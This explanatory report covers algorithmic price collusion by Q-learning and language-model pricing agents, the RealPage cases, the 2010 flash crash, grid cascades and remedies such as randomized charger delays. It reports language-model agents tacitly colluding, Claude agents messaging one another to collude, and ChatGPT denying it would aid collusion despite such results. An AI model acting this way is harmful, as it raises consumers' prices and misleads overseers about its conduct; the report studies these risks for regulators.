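Theory also supports the reply. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning programs learn a grim trigger strategy, in which a single price cut ends cooperation for good. Calvano and colleagues never saw this strategy in their runs. They reason that one program would sooner or later cut its price at random while learning, which would leave both stuck at low prices.

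A rival can react to a price cut without making the cut unprofitable. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which tested another kind of learning program, tracked profits for 100 periods after a forced price cut. In about 20% of the simulations where the cut was profitable, the programs still showed a pattern of reward and punishment, but it was too weak to deter the cut. More learning did not strengthen the pattern. A tester therefore has to add up the profits after the cut as well as check whether the rival responded.

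On balance, the forced cuts and the control experiments are strong evidence that the 2020 programs were colluding in the strict sense. The battery result shows why we can't assume the same of other programs and need to test each one separately.

| Test | If punishment supports the price | If poor learning supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price | The rival responds and the cut loses money overall | The cut makes money overall |
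| Remove the programs' memory of past prices | Prices fall towards the competitive level | Prices may stay high |
| Make the programs explore more | Prices can stay high | Prices fall |
| Add a rival with a better program | It finds that undercutting doesn't pay | It undercuts and gains customers |

Customers pay the same whether retaliation or poor exploration keeps prices high, but the remedies differ. If programs avoid price cuts because retaliation makes them unprofitable, teaching the programs to optimize better could entrench the high price, so the remedy has to weaken the retaliation. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) gives a condition under which programs cannot settle on punishment strategies. Its guarantee covers only collusion that depends on threats, so it would not help when prices are high because of poor exploration. For those cases, Abada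 and Lambin suggest that a regulator could intervene while the programs are learning or require them to learn in a decentralized way. A better-informed competitor might also bring prices down without a regulator.

### German petrol stations

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely see which sellers use pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu worked around this problem by studying German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to the stations around 2017.

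The researchers looked for abrupt, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. They measured how often the station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if its behaviour shifted on more than one of these measures at about the same time.

A station manager might buy pricing software because local profits are already rising, which would make the software look more effective than it is. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software elsewhere, since a decision at a brand's headquarters is unlikely to depend on conditions around one station.

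In the published version, adopting pricing algorithms raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted. A 2020 draft reported a 28% increase in two-station markets where both stations had adopted, beginning about a year after the second station adopted.

The stations without competitors serve as a control, because they should have gained too if the software raised margins by forecasting demand better. The software also had no effect when only one of two rivals adopted it, which suggests that the interaction between the programs mattered. The year's delay is consistent with programs that needed time to learn.

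But the study infers adoption from behaviour, so it must have misclassified some stations. It also could not examine the software or force a price cut to see whether rivals would punish it. Two neighbouring stations might have bought their software from the same supplier, which would make this a case of shared software instead of separate learning. The result is good evidence that widespread adoption can weaken competition, but it doesn't show how.

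Customers could easily miss the change. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre (an assumed figure), a 28% increase in that margin would add about 2 cents a litre to the price, or just over a euro on a 50-litre tank.

Evidence from other industries is less direct. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Firms with growing market power might be the most likely to invest in such software, so the correlation alone does not show that AI raised their prices.

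### Language models as sellers

A language model doesn't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds, which removes one of the main objections to the Q-learning results. Fish and colleagues first tested whether models could set prices for a seller with no competitors. OpenAI's GPT-4 found the best price in all three runs, and within 100 periods it was earning at least 99% of the possible profit almost all the time.

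They then put two GPT-4 agents into Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw both agents' prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, wrote notes for its next turn and chose a price. The agents could not exchange messages and were not told that the competitor was a computer.

Both agents had instructions to maximize long-run profit. Fish and colleagues compared two ways of finishing those instructions, with 21 runs of each:

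- The profit wording repeated that the agent should avoid actions that would undermine profitability.
- The sales wording said that a price below the competitor's would typically sell more of the product.

Neither wording mentioned cooperation or retaliation, and both led to prices above the competitive level. With the profit wording, profits came close to the monopoly level and some prices went above the monopoly price. With the sales wording, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6 on Fish and colleagues' scale, an index of 0.55.

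When asked, agents given either wording answered every time that a lower price would typically sell more, so a gap in information does not explain the difference. A business owner could easily write either sentence without thinking about competition law.

Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits barely lowered prices either. In theory this should weaken collusion, as lowering the discount factor δ mostly did with Q-learning, but the average price stayed close to its level under the sales wording. The agents' notes mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future.

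Fish and colleagues also investigated why prices were high. They found 239 sentences in the agents' written plans that mentioned price wars, 221 of which were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with one of these warnings, cleared its other notes and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, while inserting a plan to undercut the rival lowered it by 0.038. The plans therefore influenced the prices, but each effect was only about 5% of the monopoly markup, and clearing the notes may have caused some of it.

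The evidence that language-model agents punish price cuts is weaker than the evidence for Q-learning programs. When a rival had cut its price by 10 cents, an agent tended to cut its own in the next period by about 1 cent with the profit wording and about 0.2 cents with the sales wording. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs responded to an 18-cent cut by cutting their own price by about 24 cents. The comparison is rough because the language-model figures average over ordinary price movements, and a sudden deep cut might provoke a stronger reaction. But an average response of 1 cent to a 10-cent cut would hardly deter a rival from cutting its price.

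When one agent had the profit wording and the other the sales wording, the one with the sales wording charged less and earned more than its rival. It might have earned still more if both had kept their prices high, so this result doesn't quite prove that undercutting pays. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any learning program producing prices above the competitive level without human design. The agents colluded by that definition, but a test with forced price cuts would be needed to tell whether they colluded in the stricter sense.

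The instructions also made a large difference in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item they valued equally, so competition should push the bids up to that value. Each agent's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value when the agents were reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when they were reminded that higher bids win more often.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, using the profit wording. The average price was 1.79, which is 71% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The average profit was 27.19, an index of 0.43, and the median run had an index of 0.60. If both agents had charged exactly 1.79 throughout, the index would have been 0.89, so their prices must have varied considerably. GPT-5.2 earned less than GPT-4 had with the same wording, but the problem remained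 after two years of progress. In separate work in 2025, Fish and others found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

These experiments are still simple, with two sellers, one product each and a market that never changes. Prices stayed high even with random shocks to demand or a better product for one seller. Fish and colleagues did not test the effect of letting new sellers enter. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) has since examined how to reduce the effect on prices.

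Agents that can talk to one another may not need to collude tacitly. In 2026, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses, published an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Fish and colleagues, the models communicated with one another to collude. If people had done this, it would have been an explicit agreement. This kind of collusion is easier to detect than tacit collusion because an auditor can read the messages.

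Asking a model about its intentions is a poor test. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not and called such conduct illegal and unethical, although the same family of models had already produced the near-monopoly profits.

### Where the law stands

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies to agreements between firms. Two sellers who independently keep prices high do not break it just by doing so. The largest US case on pricing algorithms therefore concerns shared software.

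RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added several large landlords as defendants in January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case record, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc.* In a 2026 filing about one landlord, Willow Bridge, the department argued that landlords license the software and give it private data about their leases, understanding that this is likely to align their prices with competitors'. The government treats the arrangement with RealPage as the illegal agreement, so it doesn't have to show that the landlords spoke to one another.

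RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information* gives its main terms:

- The software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only once the data is at least 12 months old.
- It must remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned competitors' prices.
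- It must stop running surveys to collect sensitive information, and a court-appointed monitor will check that it complies.

RealPage denied wrongdoing and said it had settled to avoid lengthy litigation. In May 2026 the government was still defending the settlement against a group that wanted tougher enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A federal judge in North Carolina has since approved the settlement, according to the local broadcaster WSOC-TV.

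The litigation continued after the approval. RealPage argued that the federal settlement had made the states' claims moot, and the states asked the court to reject this, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. One landlord, LivCor, settled with nine states for $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Renters had also brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court has approved settlements in that litigation too.

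These settlements restrict the use of private data much more than the use of public prices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge bars the company's own pricing software from using other firms' private data, even for training. But the software may still use advertised rents, which the judgment doesn't count as private. The Q-learning programs and the language models had no information about their rivals except posted prices. The RealPage remedy therefore breaks up a shared service without preventing tacit collusion between separate programs.

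State laws go further in some respects. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and it forbids coercing another firm to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. It also helps plaintiffs get a case past its opening stage. Two shops that give the same language model their rivals' prices might fall within the definition, but a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

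New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, is stricter but applies only to rented homes. It forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that gathers information from several landlords and uses it to recommend prices or lease terms.

The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors (2023) treat an algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, much like an employee. A firm can't escape liability by saying that the software chose the price, and competitors that exchange sensitive information through a shared pricing tool risk breaking the law. But a breach still requires some form of agreement or coordination, and European law allows firms to adapt independently to the prices they see. It is much less clear how the law would treat two firms that bought separate programs in good faith if those programs then learned to punish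 each other's price cuts.

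## Trace how automatic reactions can spread into a crash

Unlike the oscillations in a real-time electricity market, a cascade consists of automatic reactions that all push the same way, each helping to trigger the next. For example, batteries that all recharge when a shortage warning is issued make the shortage worse. The best-documented cascade began in an electronic futures market in Chicago in 2010 and spread to the whole US stock market within minutes.

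### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Traders in this market buy and sell the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was then worth about $55,000. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in two reports, listed on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of the second report. All times are New York time.

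- 2:32 pm: With prices already volatile and buyers becoming scarce, a mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owns. The program aims to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however quickly that completes the sale.
- 2:32 to 2:41: High-frequency traders, whose programs trade many times a second and hold each position briefly, buy some of the contracts. Longer-term investors buy others. So do arbitrageurs, who sell the matching shares at the same time and so carry the selling into the stock market.
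- 2:41 to 2:44: High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have accumulated. The E-mini falls by about 3%.
- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27: High-frequency traders account for over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but add only about 200 to their combined holdings. They are mostly reselling the same contracts to one another. The price falls by another 1.7%.
- 2:45:28: Waiting buy orders are down to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. A safeguard at the exchange stops trading for five seconds.
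- 2:45:33: Trading resumes. The price steadies and then rises, while the fund's program keeps selling until about 2:51.
- 3:08: The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop.

Individual shares fell later and much further. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. The one-cent trades were possible because some dealers met their duty to quote a price by posting bids so low that they never expected anyone to accept them, and these were the only bids left when the real ones disappeared. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

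Regulators found that the market dropped 5–6% in four and a half minutes during the crash, to a low 9–10% below its opening level, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). On a Dow Jones index of around 10,500, a 5–6% fall is about 525 to 630 points. The paper also repeats the common statement that the Dow lost about 1,000 points in those four and a half minutes, which is misleading because the rest of that loss came earlier in the day.

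The fund's volume rule helps explain the speed. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then resold contracts to one another until volume reached 40,000 a minute, the program would aim to sell 3,600, even though no new investors had arrived to buy them. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,700 a minute on average. The regulators found that the same company had earlier taken more than five hours to complete a sale of similar size, using methods based on price and time as well as volume.

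Meanwhile, many buyers had withdrawn. An advisory committee to the CFTC and the SEC concluded that some automated traders stop trading when they are uncertain, while others sell their holdings and leave the market. Either choice can protect a firm that no longer trusts its data, but it leaves fewer buyers for everyone else.

### The dispute over causes

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade over four days, including which accounts bought and sold. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders, which made about 34% of all trades by volume in the three days before the crash. They used the term "market makers" for a larger group of slower accounts that also bought and sold all day without building up large positions.

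Neither group could have absorbed the fund's sale, because their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of the difference, many of them probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares to offset their purchases.

Two versions of the same paper describe the role of high-frequency traders somewhat differently. In an early draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The final version reports that they did not significantly change their usual trading pattern as prices fell, while the market makers did.

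These findings are compatible. On ordinary days, high-frequency traders did 34% of the aggressive selling (selling that accepts a waiting buyer's price) overall, but 55% of it in the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step. This habit moves the price only slightly when many orders are waiting, but can move it much further when there are hardly any. High-frequency traders could therefore have amplified the fall without changing their programs. Kirilenko and colleagues do not draw a causal conclusion, because prices and holdings affect each other and their data don't include orders that never traded.

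A second account concerns Navinder Sarao, a London trader who used spoofing, which means placing orders and cancelling them before they trade so that others see demand or supply that isn't real. In 2015 the CFTC alleged that his program had applied close to $200 million of selling pressure for over two hours just before the crash, and had contributed to the conditions that led to it. According to a court order reported by Hedgeweek, his orders made up 20–29% of sell orders waiting in the market. He changed them more than 81,000 times that day, and only 81 contracts traded.

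Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. In the settlement announced by the CFTC (2016), he admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. He made at least $12.8 million from the scheme, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*.

These admissions establish that Sarao broke the law on the day of the crash, but not that he caused it. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall began. Aldrich and colleagues tested whether large numbers of orders far from the current price, like Sarao's, predicted later price changes. They found little or no relationship and concluded that he was very unlikely to have caused the crash. An analysis in farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication, found that on most days his effect on the price was close to the smallest possible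 change. Neither analysis can rule out that some program reacted to the imbalance and withdrew, since researchers don't have the programs' code.

In a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen ask why the fall spread so widely. American shares trade on many exchanges, and arbitrageurs normally keep their prices aligned by buying where a share is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this arbitrage broke down, so a seller in one market could reach only the buyers in that market. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen reports that prices stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices separated first were the first to crash. At the widest gap, E-minis were on offer for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. He estimates that the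 large seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million as a result.

Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Traders may have stopped linking the markets because prices were already moving too fast. Ananth Madhavan's *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* also found that measures of fragmentation helped explain the most extreme price moves.

The large sale into a market with few buyers is still the best-supported explanation of how the crash began. Aldrich and colleagues reached the same conclusion as the regulators using much more detailed data, including orders as well as trades. Fast resale and broken links between markets better explain why the fall was so deep and why some shares lost almost all their value. Sarao's orders may have added to the strain, but the evidence that they were necessary for the crash is weak.

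### A threshold model

A simple model shows how a market can absorb one shock but collapse after a barely larger one. Suppose 100 programs each hold the same amount of one stock, and each sells once, when the price has fallen by a certain percentage. Every sale lowers the price by 0.1 percentage points.

If each percentage point contains five evenly spread thresholds, a 1% fall triggers five sales. Those sales lower the price by another 0.5%, which triggers more sales. With 20 thresholds per point, a 1% fall triggers 20 sales, which lower the price by another 2%.

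| Round | Programs that have sold, 5 per point | Total fall | Programs that have sold, 20 per point | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 5 | 1.5% | 20 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 7 | 1.7% | 60 | 7.0% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.8% | 100 | 11.0% |
| 4 | 9 | 1.9% | 100 | 11.0% |

In the first market, the shock roughly doubles and the selling stops. In the second, it stops only because nobody has anything left to sell. The multiplier g is the number of thresholds per percentage point times the effect of one sale:

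Total fall = first shock / (1 − g), if g is below 1

Here g is 0.5 in the first market and 2 in the second. When g is above 1, the size of the first shock hardly matters. In the second market, a fall of 0.05% would reach the first threshold, and all 100 programs would still sell.

Real thresholds tend to cluster because people choose round numbers. Suppose 70 of the programs have thresholds spaced every 0.2 points and the other 30 all sell at exactly 2%. A shock of 1.0% grows to a fall of 1.9% and stops just below the cluster. A shock of 1.1% reaches 2.0%, the 30 programs sell together, and the fall ends at 8.1%. An analyst who had seen the market absorb a hundred shocks of up to 1% would have no warning of this.

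Each sale also lowers the price more as buyers leave during a crash. If three-quarters of the buyers leave and each sale then lowers the price by 0.4 points instead of 0.1, the first market's multiplier, g, rises from 0.5 to 2, even though the selling programs haven't changed. On 6 May the E-mini lost over 99% of its waiting buy orders. Programs that buy after a fall reduce the multiplier. If each percentage point of decline in the original market triggered three of these programs as well as the five sellers, and each purchase had an equal and opposite effect to a sale, g would drop from 0.5 to 0.2.

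The model leaves out much of what happened in 2010. The fund's program responded to volume, not price, and nothing in the model produces a recovery. The model fits other orders better, such as the instructions many small investors had left to sell a share if it fell to a set price. The regulators found that falling prices triggered many of these orders after 2:45, when few buyers were left for individual shares.

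### Solar inverters that switched off together

Germany's electricity grid once had a similar problem, with every threshold set at the same value. From the mid-2000s, its connection rules required small solar systems to disconnect immediately if the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. The inverter, which converts the panels' output into the grid's alternating current, is the part that disconnects. A frequency above 50 Hz means that generation exceeds demand, so switching off one solar roof helps slightly. The rule was harmless while there were few such roofs.

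By 2011 Germany had well over 10 GW of solar panels, while the European grid kept fast reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW. If the grid reached 50.2 Hz on a sunny day with a 2 GW surplus, and 10 GW of solar power then disconnected, the surplus would become an 8 GW shortage. The frequency would fall sharply, and relays might have to disconnect whole districts to stop the fall.

Such a high frequency is rare, but the north-eastern part of the European grid briefly reached about 51.4 Hz when the grid broke into three parts on 4 November 2006.

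A 2012 German regulation required refits for about 315,000 existing solar systems larger than 10 kW, with deadlines up to the end of 2014. Where the inverter allowed it, technicians changed the settings so that output fell gradually as frequency rose. They gave the other inverters cut-off points spread between 50.3 and 51.5 Hz. New systems had to reduce their output by 40% for each hertz above 50.2. At 50.3 Hz, 10 GW of solar panels following that rule would shed 0.4 GW instead of all 10 GW.

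### Data centres in Virginia

In July 2024 data centres, which use electricity instead of supplying it, caused the opposite imbalance. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grids, describes the event in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The review does not name the state, but PJM, the regional grid operator, places the event in the area served by Dominion, Virginia's largest electricity company.

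At about 7 pm on 10 July, a surge protector failed on a 230 kV line. Protective equipment cut the power to the line within 42 milliseconds, as it should. It then tried to restore the line, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit and voltage dip. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds.

Data centres have batteries to carry their computers through such dips. Many were also set to switch to their backup supply after three dips, typically within one minute, and to stay there until somebody reconnected them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres.

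The data centres' rule and the power line's repeated attempts to reconnect were each reasonable, but together they caused a failure. NERC's timings show that if the line had skipped its second attempt at each end, no one-minute period would have contained three dips, and the usual counting rule would not have been triggered.

The grid coped, with its frequency rising only to 60.047 Hz. After the voltage reached 7% above normal, operators switched off equipment that had been supporting it. This was more a shared trigger than a cascade, because the data centres reacted to what happened on the line, not to one another disconnecting.

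An event two years later included that further step. On 22 July 2026, another 230 kV line failed in northern Virginia, and protective equipment again isolated it correctly. According to preliminary findings presented by PJM and Dominion, 2,970 MW of data-centre demand disconnected first. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, which caused a second group of data centres, using 1,099 MW, to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW, about 290 MW less than the two groups combined. The findings don't explain the gap, though some demand may have returned before the second group disconnected.

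High voltage caused a much worse cascade in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that generators disconnected as the voltage rose, and that losing them raised the voltage further. Both countries lost almost all power.

In all these cases, equipment that protected itself also withdrew supply or demand that the rest of the grid relied on. Other large users besides data centres have sensitive settings. NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) describes cryptocurrency mines that cut their demand during ordinary, correctly handled faults.

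PJM compares the problem to its earlier one with wind and solar inverters, whose settings also disconnected them during minor disturbances. It agreed on voluntary guidelines for inverters in 2019. In July 2026, six days before the second Virginia event, the US energy regulator ordered NERC to write binding standards for computing loads. PJM expects the standards for staying connected during a disturbance to come in 2027.

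### Trading halts and price bands

Unlike a power grid, a market can pause. Exchanges use two main safeguards. A trading halt stops all trading for a set time when the price moves too far. A price band forbids trades outside a range around recent prices, and often leads to a halt if the price stays at the edge of that range.

In 2010, the E-mini's safeguard halted trading for five seconds when the next trades would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, about half a percent. Traders could add, change or cancel orders during the halt, but no trades could take place. The exchange then reopened with an auction that matched all the waiting orders at one price. In the threshold model, a halt like this helps if it brings buyers back. If their return cuts the effect of each sale from 0.4 points to 0.1, the multiplier falls from 2 to 0.5 and the selling dies out.

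The E-mini's price began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed, and many people credit the halt. Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause. During the crash, reports of trades in SPY reached the market later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to mark these reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could tell which prices were out of date. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and say the halt may still have been necessary.

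The halt also covered only one market. More than three minutes after the E-mini reopened, Accenture shares fell to one cent. The existing rule for halting the whole US stock market did not take effect that day because it required a 10% fall in the Dow.

US regulators later tightened both safeguards. Except late in the day, trading in all shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. Each share also has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is set at 5% during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes.

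A band would have prevented the one-cent trades. But when the market opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, the bands caused nearly 1,300 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many of the 471 were funds that hold baskets of shares. Arbitrageurs normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they could not easily do so while the fund or some of the shares it held were halted.

A known limit can also make investors sell earlier, which economists call the magnet effect. An investor who planned to sell after a 7% fall may sell at 4.5% if trading will stop at 5%, for fear of being unable to sell later. In the threshold model with five programs per percentage point, if the 20 programs with thresholds between 5% and 9% all move them to between 4% and 5%, that range will contain 25 thresholds and have a multiplier of 2.5. A fall that reaches 4% will then almost certainly continue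 to the 5% limit.

China's experience in January 2016 seems to fit this pattern. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It halted trading on its first day, 4 January. On 7 January the market reached the first limit within 15 minutes of opening, then hit the second a couple of minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. Chinese shares were under pressure for other reasons that week, so the speed of the fall doesn't prove a magnet effect, but the narrow gap between the two limits gave people an obvious reason to sell quickly.

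The American limits are further apart. They stopped the market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed trading, and found no significant magnet effect. We can't know what would have happened without the halts, but the comparison with China suggests that a limit's design matters as much as having one.

### AI trading programs that behave alike

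Several authorities have warned that AI could make trading programs more similar. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms relying on the same models or data could take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It added that a program might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely. In February 2025 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a scenario in which AI agents herd into the same trades and increase volatility. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, again listed correlated trading among AI's possible risks and reported that authorities still lacked much of the data needed to monitor it.

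These bodies based their concerns about what could happen on reasoning and earlier crashes, not on a crash that AI had caused. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs urged the Bank and the country's financial conduct regulator to run stress tests designed around AI, which would give a better idea of how large the risk is.

Experiments with language models are more reassuring about herding, which here means ignoring one's own information to follow others. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, repeated a classic laboratory study of herding with language models in place of people. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The models relied mainly on their own clues and herded less than people had. However, they did herd when following others was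 rational and the researchers explicitly guided them towards the choice that maximized profit.

Agents that herd less may still trade alike. In the experiment each model had its own clue, whereas in a real market thousands of agents may read the same headline. If they all interpret it as a reason to sell, they will all sell without copying anyone. Another 2025 experiment, by Thomas Henning and colleagues, put language models into a simulated asset market where human traders usually create a bubble. The models kept the price closer to the asset's true value, but their strategies varied less than people's. This is good for the price on a normal day, but worrying if the models share a wrong interpretation.

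Instructions also affect how agents react. The economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated market in which language models traded as value investors, trend-followers or market makers, and they kept to whichever strategy their instructions described. How much the agents in a fleet vary could therefore depend on whether their owners give them different instructions or one company writes the same instructions for everyone. These small simulated markets show how such agents can behave, but not how often real ones would cause a crash.

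In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and a flash crash followed. If 40 of the 100 programs in the threshold model acted on such a report by selling at once, their sales alone would lower the price by 4%. With the other 60 thresholds spaced at five per percentage point, further sales would deepen the fall to nearly 8%. If each of the 40 programs first checked a different source, they might not sell at all.

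## Choose a remedy and know its limits

Remedies for devices that all act at the same time range from a random delay in each device, which needs no communication, to a company that schedules every device on a street. More coordination can prevent failures that a simple rule can't, but it requires more data, and one mistake by the coordinator affects every device at once.

### Random delay

With a random delay, each device waits for its own random length of time before it starts. If the owners of one million 7 kW chargers all set them to start at midnight, the chargers would add 7 GW almost instantly without a delay, because they get the time from the internet and usually agree to within a second. (Timers that people set by hand could be several minutes off, which gave older fleets some random delay by accident.) A delay of up to 10 minutes slows the increase to 700 MW a minute, and one of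 up to 30 minutes slows it to about 233 MW a minute, but the load still reaches 7 GW.

A delay also lowers the peak if it spreads the starts over a longer period than each device runs. If devices start at evenly spread times over a period W and each runs for a time d, the largest share running at once is d/W, or all of them if d is longer than W. If pumps run for five minutes each and start over half an hour, at most a sixth of them run at once. A car that needs 10 kWh charges for about 86 minutes, so if the starts are spread over 30 minutes, all million cars still charge together for nearly an hour. Cutting the peak to 40%, or 2.8 GW, requires spreading the starts over about three and a half hours, which is the longest spread that lets every car finish within a five-hour cheap period.

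A short delay therefore treats a sudden step in demand, but does little for a street transformer that is overloaded for an hour.

In Britain the delay is a legal requirement. Under the *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a new private charger must by default wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its charging rate. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and a company must be able to adjust the maximum remotely. The delay doesn't apply if the user overrides it, if the charger has already had an equivalent random delay, or if the charger is providing a fast-response service to the grid.

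The cost to a driver is small. A car that charges for all of a five-hour cheap period starts and finishes five minutes late on average, so it takes about 0.6 kWh at the day rate instead of the night rate. If the two rates differ by 20p per kWh (an assumed figure), that costs about 12p a night. A driver whose car needs only an hour or two of charging pays nothing extra.

### The ramps that remain

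The best-known estimate of the British risk comes from Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a study for National Grid ESO, which then operated the country's electricity system. The operator's scenarios had between 12 and 26 million electric vehicles in 2035. Sygensys considered what would happen if 2% of their chargers, at 7 kW each, switched on at the same moment. This would add 1.7 GW of demand in the lowest scenario (240,000 chargers) and 3.6 GW in the highest (520,000 chargers). For comparison, each reactor at the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant, now under construction, will supply about 1.6 GW.

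The 2% is an illustration, not a forecast, and Sygensys was a start-up developing its own charging technology. Anyone can check the multiplication, but it is uncertain how many cars would share one trigger.

Sygensys concluded that randomization makes sudden changes in demand more gradual but can still leave them too fast for the grid to follow. In some scenarios, chargers without smart control draw 20 GW at their peak. If all that load moved to the start of a cheap period, a random delay of up to 10 minutes would make demand rise by 2 GW a minute, or by 1 GW a minute if only half the load moved. On one occasion, three of the cables that link Britain to other grids changed their flow together at no more than 275 MW a minute, and the grid's frequency moved just outside its operational limits. The million chargers in the example would exceed that rate with a 10-minute delay and come close to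 it with a 30-minute one.

According to the government's impact assessment, which Sygensys quotes, officials chose the ten-minute maximum because people had raised concerns about the effect on consumers, so it was not based purely on an analysis of what the grid needs.

The regulations also leave gaps. If the car's own timer controls charging, the charger's delay may not apply. Chargers come with default schedules that avoid weekday peak hours, which the law sets at 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm. Sygensys expected those fixed hours to cause new surges at 11 am and 10 pm, so a rule meant to protect the grid could make many chargers start at once.

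### Overrides and the newer British rules

The 2021 regulations let an owner cancel the delay, and the UK government intended each cancellation to apply to a single charging session. Its consultation on replacing the regulations, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), reported that some companies had read the clause as permission to switch the delay off permanently. If 10% of the million owners did that, 100,000 chargers would still start together at midnight, abruptly raising demand by 700 MW.

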